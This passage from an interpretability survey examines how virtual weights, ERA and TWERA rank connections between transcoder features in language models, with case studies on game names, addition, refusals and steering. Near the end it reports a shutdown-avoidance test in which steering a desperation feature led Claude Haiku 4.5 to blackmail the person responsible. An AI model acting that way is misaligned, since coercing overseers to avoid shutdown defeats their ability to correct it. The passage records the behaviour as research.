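The last factor is a fixed number, computed like a virtual weight but with the head's OV matrix between the two feature vectors. The middle factor, the attention weight, is the share of the head's attention that goes to token $s$ when the head writes to token $t$, and it changes with the prompt. Suppose the fixed factor is 0.8 and the source has an activation of 5. The source adds 3.6 to the target's input if the attention weight is 0.9, but only 0.2 if it is 0.05. We can't tell which case applies from the feature vectors and the source's activation.

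The fixed factor can still be informative. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT2-small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 37. They computed the fixed connections from first-layer features through one head in layer 9 to the relevant features in layer 10. The strongest came from features that respond to two-digit numbers, although such numbers make up only 100 of more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

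One could extend ERA to a head by averaging the product of the source's activation and the attention weight over the tokens where the target fires. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does something similar for input tokens, treating the head's total attention to a token as that token's activation. This leaves a fixed weight for each token, head and feature, which is manageable with one layer and four heads.

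A deeper model has many more paths between two features. Ameisen and colleagues write the frozen connection between the features as a sum over these paths. At each layer, the signal either stays in the residual stream or passes through one head, which multiplies it by an attention weight and an OV matrix. With 12 heads per layer and five layers to cross, there are 13⁵ = 371,293 paths, even before counting the tokens they may pass through, and the virtual weight describes only one of them.

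The part of a connection that passes through attention heads may also be spread across many of them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) measures how much each head contributes to the connections between features. In a case study on GPT-2, it took more than forty heads to account for 80% of the total attribution. After additional training that made attention sparse, five were enough.

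Even a complete set of head-based weights would not explain why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". The attribution graph shows "Sally" features feeding "say Sally" features, but not the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that led the head to attend there. ERA and TWERA miss even the connection between these features, because the "Sally" features fire on the earlier token and the "say Sally" features on the last one, so this prompt adds nothing to the connection's score.

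### Paths through other features

A source may also act on a target by changing a third feature between them. If source $i$ feeds feature $k$, and $k$ feeds target $j$, then with frozen attention the source's contribution along this path is

$$a_i\,V_{ik}\;\mathbb{1}(a_k > 0)\;V_{kj}$$

Whether $k$ is active depends on the input, so this path has no fixed weight either. If the direct virtual weight $V_{ij}$ is zero, ERA and TWERA are zero too, however strongly the source drives the target through $k$.

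The two steps do appear separately, as a score from $i$ to $k$ and another from $k$ to $j$. But both scores are averages, so a reader can't safely chain them to conclude that $i$ drives $j$. Suppose $k$ fires on two groups of tokens. On one group, $i$ drives $k$ but another source silences $j$. On the other, $i$ is inactive and $k$ drives $j$. Both scores are large, although $i$ never drives $j$.

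On a single prompt, this problem doesn't arise, because every step uses the same activations. Ameisen and colleagues added up the strengths of all paths in an attribution graph to estimate how much each feature influences the output. They removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. The estimate that included indirect paths predicted the size of the change better than the direct connection to the output did.

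Virtual weights leave out less of this with a CLT. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. When the CLT collapses a chain of features into one feature, the virtual weight includes the whole chain.

### Normalisation

Even on the direct route, the residual attribution $a_i V_{ij}$ is not exactly an activation times a constant, because of layer normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, explain that most of this operation can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights. The exception is division by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the numbers in the token's vector, which the model has to recompute for every token. If the target reads the normalised vector, the source contributes

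$$\frac{a_i V_{ij}}{\sigma(t)}$$

This can change the ranking of a target's sources across tokens, but not within one token, where all their contributions share the same $\sigma$. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector of the first token in a text is close to ten times as long as the others. A source that feeds a target only on first tokens could therefore have the same ERA as one that feeds it on other tokens, but only about a tenth of the effect.

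This is easy to correct. The scale $\sigma$ doesn't depend on the source, so one can divide each activation by it before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i}{\sigma}\right] V_{ij}$$

The result still factors into a weight and a statistic. The published formulas for ERA and TWERA don't include this division.

A second error is harder to remove. The source is part of the vector whose spread determines $\sigma$, so removing the source changes the scale for everything else. For a small contribution $c = a_i d_i$, the change in the target's input is approximately

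$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[c \cdot e_j - (\hat{x} \cdot c)(\hat{x} \cdot e_j)\Big]$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the direction of the residual stream on that token, after subtracting the mean. The first term is the usual attribution. Freezing the scale, as attribution graphs do, discards the second. Both terms shrink in proportion to the source's activation, so the relative error does not vanish for weak sources.

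*Observable Propagation* (2023) suggests that the second term barely changes what a target responds to. Dunefsky and Cohan computed feature vectors with and without the normalisation, and the cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.998. They also note that the scale varies with input length. A small change in the target's direction can still matter for a source that has a small virtual weight and writes mostly along the stream's own direction.

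Baroni and colleagues measured the error from freezing the scale for whole attention heads in GPT2-small. They estimated each head's direct effect on the model's score for the correct next token with the scale frozen, and compared this with the effect of removing the head and recomputing the scale. The average error was 49% of the average true effect. The error may differ for pairs of transcoder features, but this one is large enough that we can't assume freezing the scale is harmless.

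Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, write the attribution in a form that makes the dependence on the input explicit:

$$a_i\,\big(d_i \cdot J(t) \cdot e_j\big)$$

The matrix $J(t)$ represents the effect of attention and normalisation between the two features on token $t$. Replacing $J(t)$ with the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, gives the virtual weight.

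Some models avoid the normalisation problem. The one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has no normalisation, so its direct weights are exact. Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from existing GPT-2 models by replacing $\sigma$ with a fixed average, one place at a time, as they continued training. For GPT-2 XL, the largest, this raised the loss by about 0.03 on their filtered test set. In the small model, the error for attention heads fell to zero. But a gradient-based estimate of the effect of replacing vectors from one prompt with those from another did not become more accurate, and the researchers suspected that the transformer's other nonlinearities were responsible.

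## Whether the corrected weights are still input-invariant

Ameisen and colleagues want global weights that do not depend on context but still describe what the network does across all contexts, which is hard to achieve. The virtual weight is the same in every context but contains no information about which contexts occur. ERA and TWERA take that information from a dataset.

Dunefsky and colleagues use "input-invariant" for a term that does not depend on the model's input after training. Only the virtual weight meets this definition. ERA and TWERA are constant only for a given dataset. Each pair of features then has one score, which applies to every prompt. Whether another dataset would give similar scores has to be measured.

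| Quantity | Changes with the prompt? | Changes with the dataset used for averaging? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | No | No |
| ERA, conditional ERA, TWERA | No | Yes, by an amount that differs between pairs |
| Residual attribution on one token | Yes | No |

Even the virtual weights depend on data, because the transcoder learned its features from a particular body of text. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training distribution could still have learned a different function from the model's, and could make large errors on other inputs. In one of their examples, a user scrambles the spelling and capitalization of a request to write malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens in the attribution graph were error nodes, which represent the part of the MLP output that the CLT fails to reproduce. The researchers could not trace where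 the refusal features got their input. The virtual weights are the same on this prompt as on any other, but here they explain little of what the model does.

### Mixing two kinds of text

Large datasets mix different kinds of text, and the definitions of ERA and TWERA determine how the scores depend on that mixture. Anthropic trained the CLTs for its 18-layer model on pretraining text, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku it added fine-tuning data. The corpus for the tiny one-layer transformer consists of English documents and code.

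Suppose a share $\lambda_k$ of the tokens comes from domain $k$, and the shares add up to 1. The average of any quantity over the whole dataset is then the average of its domain averages, weighted by the shares. ERA is a fixed number times one such average, so

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \sum_k \lambda_k\, V_{ij}^{\text{ERA},k}$$

where $V_{ij}^{\text{ERA},k}$ is the ERA from domain $k$ alone.

TWERA is a ratio of two averages, which makes the rule slightly longer. Let $\mu_k$ be the target's mean activation over all tokens in domain $k$, including those on which it is silent. By the definition of TWERA, the domain average of $a_i a_j V_{ij}$ equals $\mu_k$ times the domain's TWERA. Mixing the numerator and the denominator separately gives

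$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\, \mu_k\, V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA},k}}{\sum_k \lambda_k\, \mu_k}$$

Each domain is weighted by its share of the target's total activation. Conditional ERA uses the same rule but replaces $\mu_k$ with the fraction of tokens on which the target fires.

Take a connection with a TWERA of 4.0 in code and 0.5 in prose. The target's mean activation is 0.5 in code and 0.1 in prose. If a tenth of the dataset is code, the TWERA is

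$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5 \times 4.0 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.245}{0.14} = 1.75$$

With equal amounts of code and prose, the target-weighted value is 1.025/0.30, or about 3.42. Suppose the target activates at 5 whenever it fires. It then fires on 10% of code tokens and 2% of prose tokens, so the ERA is 0.4 in code and 0.01 in prose.

| Share of code in the dataset | Weight of code in TWERA | TWERA | ERA |
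|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 1.75 | 0.049 |
| 50% | 83% | 3.42 | 0.205 |

The model and transcoder are the same in both rows, but TWERA nearly doubles and ERA more than quadruples. ERA increases more because it also rises with how often the target fires, and the target fires more often in code.

The order of a target's sources can change too. Suppose a second source has a TWERA of 2.5 in both domains, and therefore in any mixture of them. It ranks above the first source when 10% of the text is code and below it when half is, with the switch at about 21%. If a researcher publishes the ranking without the dataset's composition, readers can't tell whether it applies to their own data.

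Both rules are averages with non-negative weights, which limits the damage. A mixed score always lies between the lowest and highest domain scores, and domain scores can't cancel each other because they all have the sign of the virtual weight.

As an easy precaution, a researcher can store the totals from the pass over the data separately for each domain. The mixture rules then give the score for any blend of those domains without running the model again. This takes more storage, and it can't supply scores for a domain that was never sampled.

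Choosing a dataset includes choosing how to prepare the text. For their own feature analyses, Golimblevskaia and colleagues split documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, into sentences, dropped the shortest and longest 5%, and deleted duplicates. A feature that needs several paragraphs of context would rarely fire on single sentences, so an ERA computed on them would be close to zero for all of the feature's inputs.

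### What a zero means

Most pairs of features never fire together in a sample and score exactly zero. Suppose a pair fires together on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and a researcher draws $N$ tokens independently. The chance of missing every co-activation is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If two features co-activate at a rate of $p$ per token, the probability of seeing no co-activations in $N$ tokens is about $e^{-pN}$, which falls to 5% when $pN = \ln 20$, or about 3. If none are seen, the rate is therefore below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. For the roughly 150 million tokens in which Ameisen and colleagues counted co-activations, that bound is one token in 50 million.

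The bound is less strict than it sounds because features fire so rarely. In the largest 18-layer CLT, a typical feature is active on one token in 114,000. Two unrelated features with that rate would fire together on one token in 13 billion, so a sample of 150 million tokens would almost certainly contain no example.

A more useful quantity is the share of the *target's* active tokens on which the source could be active. The number of trials is then the number of times the target fires, which for a typical target is about 1,300 in 150 million tokens. If the source was inactive every time, it is probably active on less than 0.23% of such tokens, so it can't be one of the main features that excite this target in this kind of text. A target that fires on one token in 10 million has only about 15 active tokens in the sample, which shows only that the source is probably active on less than 18%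 of them. If the source's activation can reach 10 and the virtual weight is 2, the true conditional ERA could be as high as 3.6 even though the measured one is zero.

Tokens in text are not independent, so these bounds are optimistic. A feature for a legal term may fire twenty times in one contract and nowhere else in a thousand documents. Suppose instead that documents are independent and equally long, and that a pair of features that co-activates in a document does so $m$ times on average. Observing no co-activations then bounds the share of documents that contain one at 3 divided by the number of documents. The bound per token is $3m/N$, so with $m = 20$, a bound of one token in 50 million becomes one in 2.5 million.

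The 95% also applies to one pair at a time. With trillions of pairs, even a small rate of misleading zeros would affect a great many connections. Ameisen and colleagues treat the absence of co-activation as only suggestive of interference and say that their sample may have missed tokens on which a connection matters.

No sample size helps with text of a different kind, because the bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the sample. In the ten-token example, source S4 has the largest virtual weight, 2.0, and a score of zero, because it never fires above 0.5. Now add an eleventh token, from some other kind of text, on which S4 fires at 2 and S3 fires at 10 as always. S4 adds 4 to the target's input and S3 adds 1. After the constant of −3, the target fires at 2. The new scores are:

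| Source | ERA, ten tokens | ERA, eleven tokens | TWERA, ten tokens | TWERA, eleven tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 4.8 | 3.43 |
| S2 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| S3 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| S4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.14 |

One token moves S4 from zero to second place under both measures. The jump is exaggerated because the dataset has only ten tokens, but the mechanism is the same in a large dataset. The connection already existed, and no token in the first sample used it.

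This is why Olah and colleagues call interference weights "real" in one sense, since the model does have these connections. They mention a hypothesis that such weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. Someone searching for such an input has no reason to stay within the distribution used to compute ERA. Olah and colleagues think that analyses of a model's alignment can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

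### What an average loses

Dunefsky and colleagues considered averaging over many inputs to get general connections from sparse autoencoders, but objected that the average discards how important a connection is on any one input.

The complaint applies equally to ERA and TWERA taken alone. S1 adds 6 to the target's input on token 1 and nothing on token 2. Its conditional ERA is 3.0 and its TWERA is 4.8, and S1 adds neither amount on any token. With transcoders, though, keeping the virtual weight avoids this loss, because multiplying it by the source's activation on a new prompt gives the residual attribution there.

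ERA and TWERA also don't show whether a source always activates its target, a question Dunefsky and colleagues ask about their Polish-surname feature, because both ignore the tokens on which the target is inactive. The fraction of the source's active tokens on which the target also fires would measure this, and it takes only two extra counts in the same pass over the data. In the original ten tokens, this fraction is one third, since S1 fires on three tokens and the target fires on one of them.

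An average can also hide a change of sign, because the same contribution from a weight may improve one prediction and worsen another. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* plots the change in loss from removing single weights, with one value per batch of 16,384 tokens. The values typically fell on both sides of zero, even for weights that clearly reduced the loss on average.

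### The objection to dataset dependence

Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA often differs greatly from the raw virtual weights. In their view, this makes it dependent on the dataset used to compute the co-activation statistics, and less reliable as a method for analyzing a model from its weights.

The conclusion is correct, since TWERA's dependence on the dataset follows from the mixture rule alone. But TWERA's divergence from the raw weights is weak evidence for it. If a source fires at 40 on every token of every text, its TWERAs are 40 times its virtual weights, yet they are the same on every dataset. Another pair's multiplier might be close to 1 on one dataset and close to 0 on the next, and a researcher who looked only at the first would see almost no divergence. Input-invariance depends on how much a pair's multiplier varies between datasets, and comparing TWERA with the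 virtual weight on a single dataset doesn't measure that.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that the raw weights are not enough on their own either. In Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, they examined a feature that fires on code for drawing plots. One of its strong inputs by virtual weight is an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". Those words in isolation do not activate the plotting feature, even though the link looks sensible. The researchers conclude that the weights show a connection, but that judging whether it is meaningful requires analyzing actual inputs. Their method, WeightLens, therefore includes a step that runs the model on candidate tokens.

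The best defence of ERA and TWERA is that many questions are about a particular distribution of inputs. Someone who asks what usually triggers a refusal in conversations with users needs a summary of those conversations, and the score should change if the dataset is replaced with patents. On this reading, the dataset is part of the question, and researchers should state it with the result. Dataset dependence is a fault only if they present the score as a property of the model.

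Keeping only the features active in a narrow domain, as Ameisen and colleagues did for addition, also depends on data. Their graph still showed raw virtual weights, but the choice of prompts determined which ones appeared.

Reporting the virtual weight beside the corrected score removes much of the disagreement, and Ameisen and colleagues do this when they plot connections ordered by TWERA. If a connection has a large positive virtual weight but a score of zero, the dataset never used it, though other inputs might. If it has a tiny virtual weight but a large score, it ranks high because its source fires strongly when the target does. The two numbers together still can't predict how a connection will behave on text that nobody has sampled.

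There appears to be no published measurement of ERA or TWERA for the same features on two different datasets, so how much the scores change in practice is unknown. The nearest evidence concerns other quantities. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* estimates a related score, effectiveness, on text from the training corpus, and the researchers tested the resulting pruned models on held-out text from the same corpus. This checks whether the scores carry over to new documents, but only to documents from the same mixture of English and code.

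Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared feature descriptions they built from 24 million tokens with descriptions they built from 2.3 billion. The larger dataset gave the best descriptions, although the smaller one stayed competitive. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because they chose examples from the whole range of activations in the small dataset and from the strongest activations in the large one.

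Some scores would probably move a good deal. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also became less general as the CLT grew. The narrower a feature is, the more its scores depend on whether a dataset happens to contain the contexts where it fires. Even when labelling addition features, they had trouble telling whether a feature responded to a limited set of inputs or only seemed to because those inputs were common in their data.

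A simple, direct test would be to compute the scores separately on code, prose and conversations, then compare each target's ranking of sources across the three. It would need a baseline, the same comparison between two random halves of one domain with each document kept whole, because scores based on few co-activations vary by chance. A pair that fires together nine times in one sample can easily do so six or twelve times in the next.

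## What the weightings show in large language models

Researchers have applied TWERA to large models and examined the connections it ranks highest. Most of the evidence is a list of one feature's strongest connections and a judgement about whether they make sense.

### The "Say a game name" feature

Ameisen and colleagues mainly discuss a feature they label "Say a game name", from their 18-layer research model, 18L. A label that begins with "say" marks an output feature, which pushes the model towards particular next tokens. The researchers listed the feature's largest positive and negative virtual weights, and many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

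When the researchers ordered the connections by TWERA instead, many more of them made sense. The two connections from the raw list that were easiest to interpret, to another "Say a game name" feature and to an "Ultimate frisbee" feature, remained, while many unrelated concepts dropped out. They conclude that interference had hidden a useful signal in the virtual weights.

TWERA also gave large values to many connections with extremely small virtual weights. Ameisen and colleagues take this to mean that TWERA relies heavily on the co-activation statistics and changes which connections look important, in addition to filtering out those with large but irrelevant weights.

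This happens because TWERA's multiplier can vary widely between sources. For example, if a target always fires at the same strength, a source with a virtual weight of 0.8 that fires at 5 on one in 1,000 of the target's active tokens has a multiplier of 0.005 and a TWERA of 0.004. A second source with a virtual weight of 0.02 that fires at 5 on all of those tokens has a TWERA of 0.1, which is 25 times larger even though its weight is 40 times smaller.

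The second source does add 0.1 to the target's input every time the target fires, so its high score is correct. But it makes the readable list harder to interpret as evidence. Researchers label features largely from the text on which they fire, so two features that fire on the same tokens tend to get related labels, whether or not one drives the other. TWERA favours pairs that fire together, so its top connections would look more sensible than the raw ones even if the virtual weights were random.

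One could check this by ranking the same sources by the multiplier alone, or by shuffling the virtual weights among the sources before multiplying. If these lists were as readable as the TWERA list, the virtual weights would add little. Ameisen and colleagues report neither comparison.

A single feature can't show how often the method works, especially one the researchers picked as an illustration. Overall, they mostly found global connections between features rather difficult to understand, which they attribute partly to influence that passes through attention.

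### Harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues do mention some successes, including one from a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers started from a feature that responds to harmful requests in general and followed its strongest connections, ranked by TWERA. Upstream they often found features for particular kinds of harm, which also fire outside conversations with the assistant. Downstream they found refusal features in later layers.

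To corroborate this, they built attribution graphs for 200 harmful prompts and sorted the features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused and had strong global connections to each other. Some respond to dangerous concepts, such as backdoors in computer security, mostly in ordinary text, and feed features that respond to many kinds of harmful user request. Transcoders trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features, so the researchers suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general response.

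This result is more informative than the game-name list because it suggests a hypothesis about training that other experiments could test. But the global weights corroborate the graphs less than they appear to. Features that matter on the same refusals are active in the same conversations, often on the same tokens. If the dataset used to compute TWERA contains such conversations, TWERA will multiply the virtual weights between these features by large factors, so even modest weights will look strong. The graphs and the global weights also use the same decoder and encoder vectors, so they would share any errors in the CLT.

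### Large weights that the data never used

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the game-name feature was typical in having large virtual weights with weak co-activation. They sampled 1,000 features, equally spread over the layers, from those that fire on their addition prompts and appear in the pruned attribution graphs. They computed the virtual weights for all the input and output connections of these features, and recorded which pairs ever fired together on about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training data.

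Most of the weights were small, and the small ones were usually unused, meaning that the features they joined never co-activated. In many of the histogram's bins, fewer than 10% of the weights were used. More importantly, a significant proportion of the positive weights were unused even beyond the 99.9999th percentile, which only one weight in a million exceeds. Because these weights are positive, they can't be what keeps their targets silent. If the researchers used their biggest CLT for 18L, which has 10 million features, the 1,000 sampled features have roughly 9 billion connections, and about 9,000 of those are beyond that percentile.

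Ameisen and colleagues call this suggestive of interference, but there are several reasons not to call it proof. First, typical features fire so rarely that chance alone would leave most pairs unused. But two unrelated features that each fire on one token in 1,000 would share about 150 tokens in this sample, so an unused connection between them would be much more surprising. The published count doesn't separate connections by how often their features fire.

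A large positive weight makes the absence of co-activation stronger evidence that a connection is unused, since a source that drives its target should fire with it more often than chance. But a target may need input from two sources at once, and the sample may not contain that combination. This is more likely here because the features come from prompts such as "calc: 36+59=", a format that is probably rare in pretraining text. Some connections that the model uses for arithmetic could therefore look unused. Counting co-activations on the addition prompts as well would show how many.

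The count also doesn't show whether the connections used on the data improve the model's predictions. Two features can fire together while the weight between them makes the predictions worse. Finding such cases requires removing weights and measuring the result, which Ameisen and colleagues did not do here.

Sources disagree about which model the count describes. Ameisen and colleagues present it as evidence about 18L. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson cite the same appendix but attribute the observation to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Turner and Batson worked on both papers, so the attribution could reflect unpublished knowledge, but a slip seems more likely. The published analysis supports the claim only for 18L. Turner, Wu and Batson are also blunter about how weak the evidence is, writing that the earlier work had suggested interference "without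 further evidence".

### Keeping the raw weights for addition

Restricting the set of features can also make connections readable, without co-activation statistics. Ameisen and colleagues did this for sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, leaving the virtual weights unchanged. In 18L, their cutoff of 10 active prompts left 2,931 features, which form about 4 million pairs.

In this small domain a researcher can describe a feature exactly, by plotting its activation for each of the 10,000 sums. Diagonal stripes in such a plot mean that the feature depends on the sum, and a regular grid means that it depends on the last digits of the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues sort the features by these plots:

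- "Add" features respond to one of the two numbers, for example to a number ending in 6.
- Lookup-table features respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9.
- Sum features respond to the result, such as a sum ending in 5.

The lookup-table features are necessary because a feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. Suppose a feature received input only from the "add" features and had to fire whenever the sum is 5. It would have to fire on both 1+4 and 2+3, so their combined input would be above twice the threshold. But 1+3 and 2+4 have the same four contributions in different pairs, so their combined input is the same. At least one of them must then be above the threshold, and the feature would fire on a wrong sum. An intermediate feature that responds to a particular combination avoids this.

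The virtual weights have the structure this argument requires. "Add" features feed lookup-table features, which feed sum features, and the sum features combine into more precise ones. For example, features that make the model say a number ending in 5 receive input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Ameisen and colleagues report that most connections in the restricted graph can be interpreted using the plots, but they don't give a percentage.

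This is better evidence than the game-name list, because the plots give each feature an exact description that doesn't rely on a reader's impression of text samples, which can easily be wrong. From ordinary text alone, the researchers had misread a "6 + 9" feature as representing a sum ending in 5, because of what tended to come after it. The virtual weights also don't use co-activation statistics, so the connections can't look sensible merely because the two features often fire together.

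Restricting the domain doesn't remove all interference. A feature that fires only for sums below 20 and one that fires only for sums above 180 could both pass the cutoff, but they would never be active on the same prompt, so a large weight between them would have no effect on addition. The approach also doesn't show what the same features do outside arithmetic. It works best where researchers can list every input, which they cannot do for refusals or game names.

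Ameisen and colleagues tested part of the addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku by changing the activations of groups of features on the prompt 36+59. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the features for "6 + 9" and for a sum ending in 5 became less active, while those for a sum of about 92 were mostly unaffected. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added the digit 9 to itself. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although adding the digit 6 to itself would predict 92. The researchers warn against overinterpreting the digits.

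These interventions confirm that the two routes to the answer are largely separate, but they are a weak test of any individual virtual weight. With attention patterns frozen, a change in one feature almost has to affect the next as the graph predicts, because both calculations multiply the same decoder and encoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues point this out, and say that the real test is whether the effects further down the chain match. One can therefore be fairly confident that a source affects its target as the weight describes, without knowing whether that effect matters to the answer.

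### Keeping only the outliers

WeightLens, the method of Golimblevskaia and colleagues, also starts from the raw weights but doesn't need a chosen domain. Because they object to TWERA's dependence on a dataset, they assume instead that a virtual weight is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others. The goal is to describe each feature by the tokens that activate it, working from the earliest layer to the last:

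1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and keep the outliers as candidate tokens.
2. Compute the virtual weights from all features in each earlier layer, keep the outliers, and add the tokens that already describe those source features to the candidates.
3. Run the model on each candidate token alone and discard the tokens that do not activate the feature.

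An outlier is a weight with a high z-score, which is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. The researchers used a threshold of 3 for connections between features and a stricter one for tokens. They applied the method to transcoders for three open models:

| Model | Token threshold | Feature threshold | Features with a validated description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 3 | 58.8% |
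| Gemma-2-2B | 4.5 | 3 | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.5 | 3 | 25.4% |

A z-score threshold of 3 is a loose filter when there are so many features. If the weights were normally distributed noise, about 0.13% of them would still have z-scores above 3. In a Gemma transcoder with about 16,000 features, that is around 22 sources per earlier layer, or more than 400 for a target in layer 20. The outlier rule alone therefore can't separate signal from interference, and much of that separation depends on the last step.

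In one case study, a feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B responds to insects that live on plants, especially their larvae. One of its strongest inputs by virtual weight was a feature for questions and FAQ pages, which the validation step removed. In another case, a feature in layer 20 fires on forms of the word "all", but the tokens with the largest direct weights to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The weights between features were a better guide than the weights from tokens here, because the layer 20 feature has a strong virtual weight from a layer 18 feature that also responds to "all". This connection also appeared in the attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all", where it added 8.03 to the layer 20 feature's input, nearly as much as the embedding of "all" did.

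Golimblevskaia and colleagues then compared the WeightLens descriptions with ones a language model had written from each feature's activating text, using about 250 features per layer of Gemma-2-2B. An automated judge rated the WeightLens descriptions as good or better on clarity and on whether the feature responds to the concept named. The text-based descriptions did better on purity, which measures whether the feature also fires on things the description leaves out. One would expect this because WeightLens tests tokens in isolation, and a feature may fire on a word by itself and on a quite different pattern in context.

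Context is the method's main weakness. Connections that stand out in the weights don't always hold across contexts, and weights in the middle layers are especially noisy because many features there respond only to specific contexts. Few features in Gemma's layer 12 had a validated description, although an average of only six are active on each token. Validation can also reject a sensible connection, such as the one between the word "plots" and the plotting feature, which doesn't fire on that word alone. However, text-based descriptions also tend to be poor for the features on which WeightLens fails.

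The percentages in the table are the closest this literature has to a success rate, but they count described features, not correct connections. A feature counts as a success if a candidate token activates it, even if that token came from the embedding step alone. When the token came from a source feature, the target firing on that token still doesn't show that the source caused it to fire. Establishing that would require removing the source's contribution and checking whether the target still fires.

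### Predicting which features change the output

The most direct published test of TWERA against the model's behaviour appears to be in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results. Goel, Kauvar and Turner used TWERA to list the downstream features that a given feature influences most, in order to predict the effect of steering, which means changing a feature's activation by hand and observing what the model does.

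Two features can look almost identical but have different effects. For a prompt that asks for the colour of grass, the researchers found two features related to green that fire on the same token, have similar example texts and promote similar words. Inhibiting the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. By TWERA, the first connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second connects to features for colour codes in programming. The researchers therefore predicted that the second would matter for a question about colour codes. When they asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

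To test whether this generalises, they collected 10 groups of 3 to 5 similar-looking features in which only one had a steering effect on a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have the effect, and varied the information it was given. The score is the correct feature's rank, rescaled to run from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5.

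| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Example texts | 0.457 |
| Example texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Example texts and downstream features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The downstream features helped more than the promoted tokens, but the gain was small. Among four features, a score of 0.457 corresponds to an average position of 2.4, and 0.355 to 2.1. Ten groups is also a very small sample. If the four features in each group were ranked at random, the average over ten groups would have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so even the best score is not much more than one standard deviation from chance. The comparison between rows is somewhat more reliable, because all four rows use the same groups.

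The researchers also applied the method to features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing the person responsible, but it normally recognises the test and refuses. One candidate feature had downstream connections that suggested acting out of desperation, while the others connected to features for merely discussing it. Only increasing that candidate's activation led the model to blackmail.

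Here, unlike in the game-name example, the TWERA list leads to predictions that an experiment can contradict, and several of them were correct. But the experiment doesn't show that the weighting was responsible, because Goel and colleagues did not also give Claude a list of downstream features ranked by raw virtual weight. Any reasonable list of connections might have produced the improvement. TWERA is also an awkward choice for ranking one source's targets, because the ranking depends on the arbitrary scale of each target. Adding rows for raw weights, ERA and TWERA divided by the target's typical activation would show which part of the score is responsible for the correct predictions.

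## Tests in toy models where the true circuit is known

In a large model, nobody has a correct list of connections to compare with a TWERA ranking. Olah and colleagues avoid this problem by training small networks to imitate a circuit they wrote down themselves. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary and to hold every claim with low confidence.

### A known circuit in a narrow layer

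The simplest network receives 100 features, each active 2% of the time, and has to output the same 100 values. Between input and output lies a layer with only 20 dimensions:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* introduced the network to study how features share dimensions. Olah and colleagues read it as a circuit in which each input feature should connect to its own output with a positive weight and to the other 99 with a weight of zero. The actual connections are the entries of $U = W^T W$, which correspond to virtual weights.

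Two copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, both had clearly positive intended weights, but an interference weight's value in one copy was unrelated to its value in the other. In 2023, Anthropic researchers saw a similar pattern in the weights from features to output tokens of a one-layer transformer, which suggests that real models have interference weights too.

In that transformer, however, the real and interference weights of one feature overlapped in size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues replaced the copying task with a more complicated circuit:

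$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ each have 128 entries, $v$ is −0.1 for every output, and the network must compute $y$ through a layer of 16 dimensions. The matrix $A$ consists of eight blocks of 16 features, with no connections between blocks. Within a block, each connection exists with probability 0.1 and has a random strength between 0 and 1. This gives about 205 true connections among 16,384 possible ones, or 1.6 per output. Each input is active 30% of the time, so about 38 are active at once, more than twice the layer's 16 dimensions.

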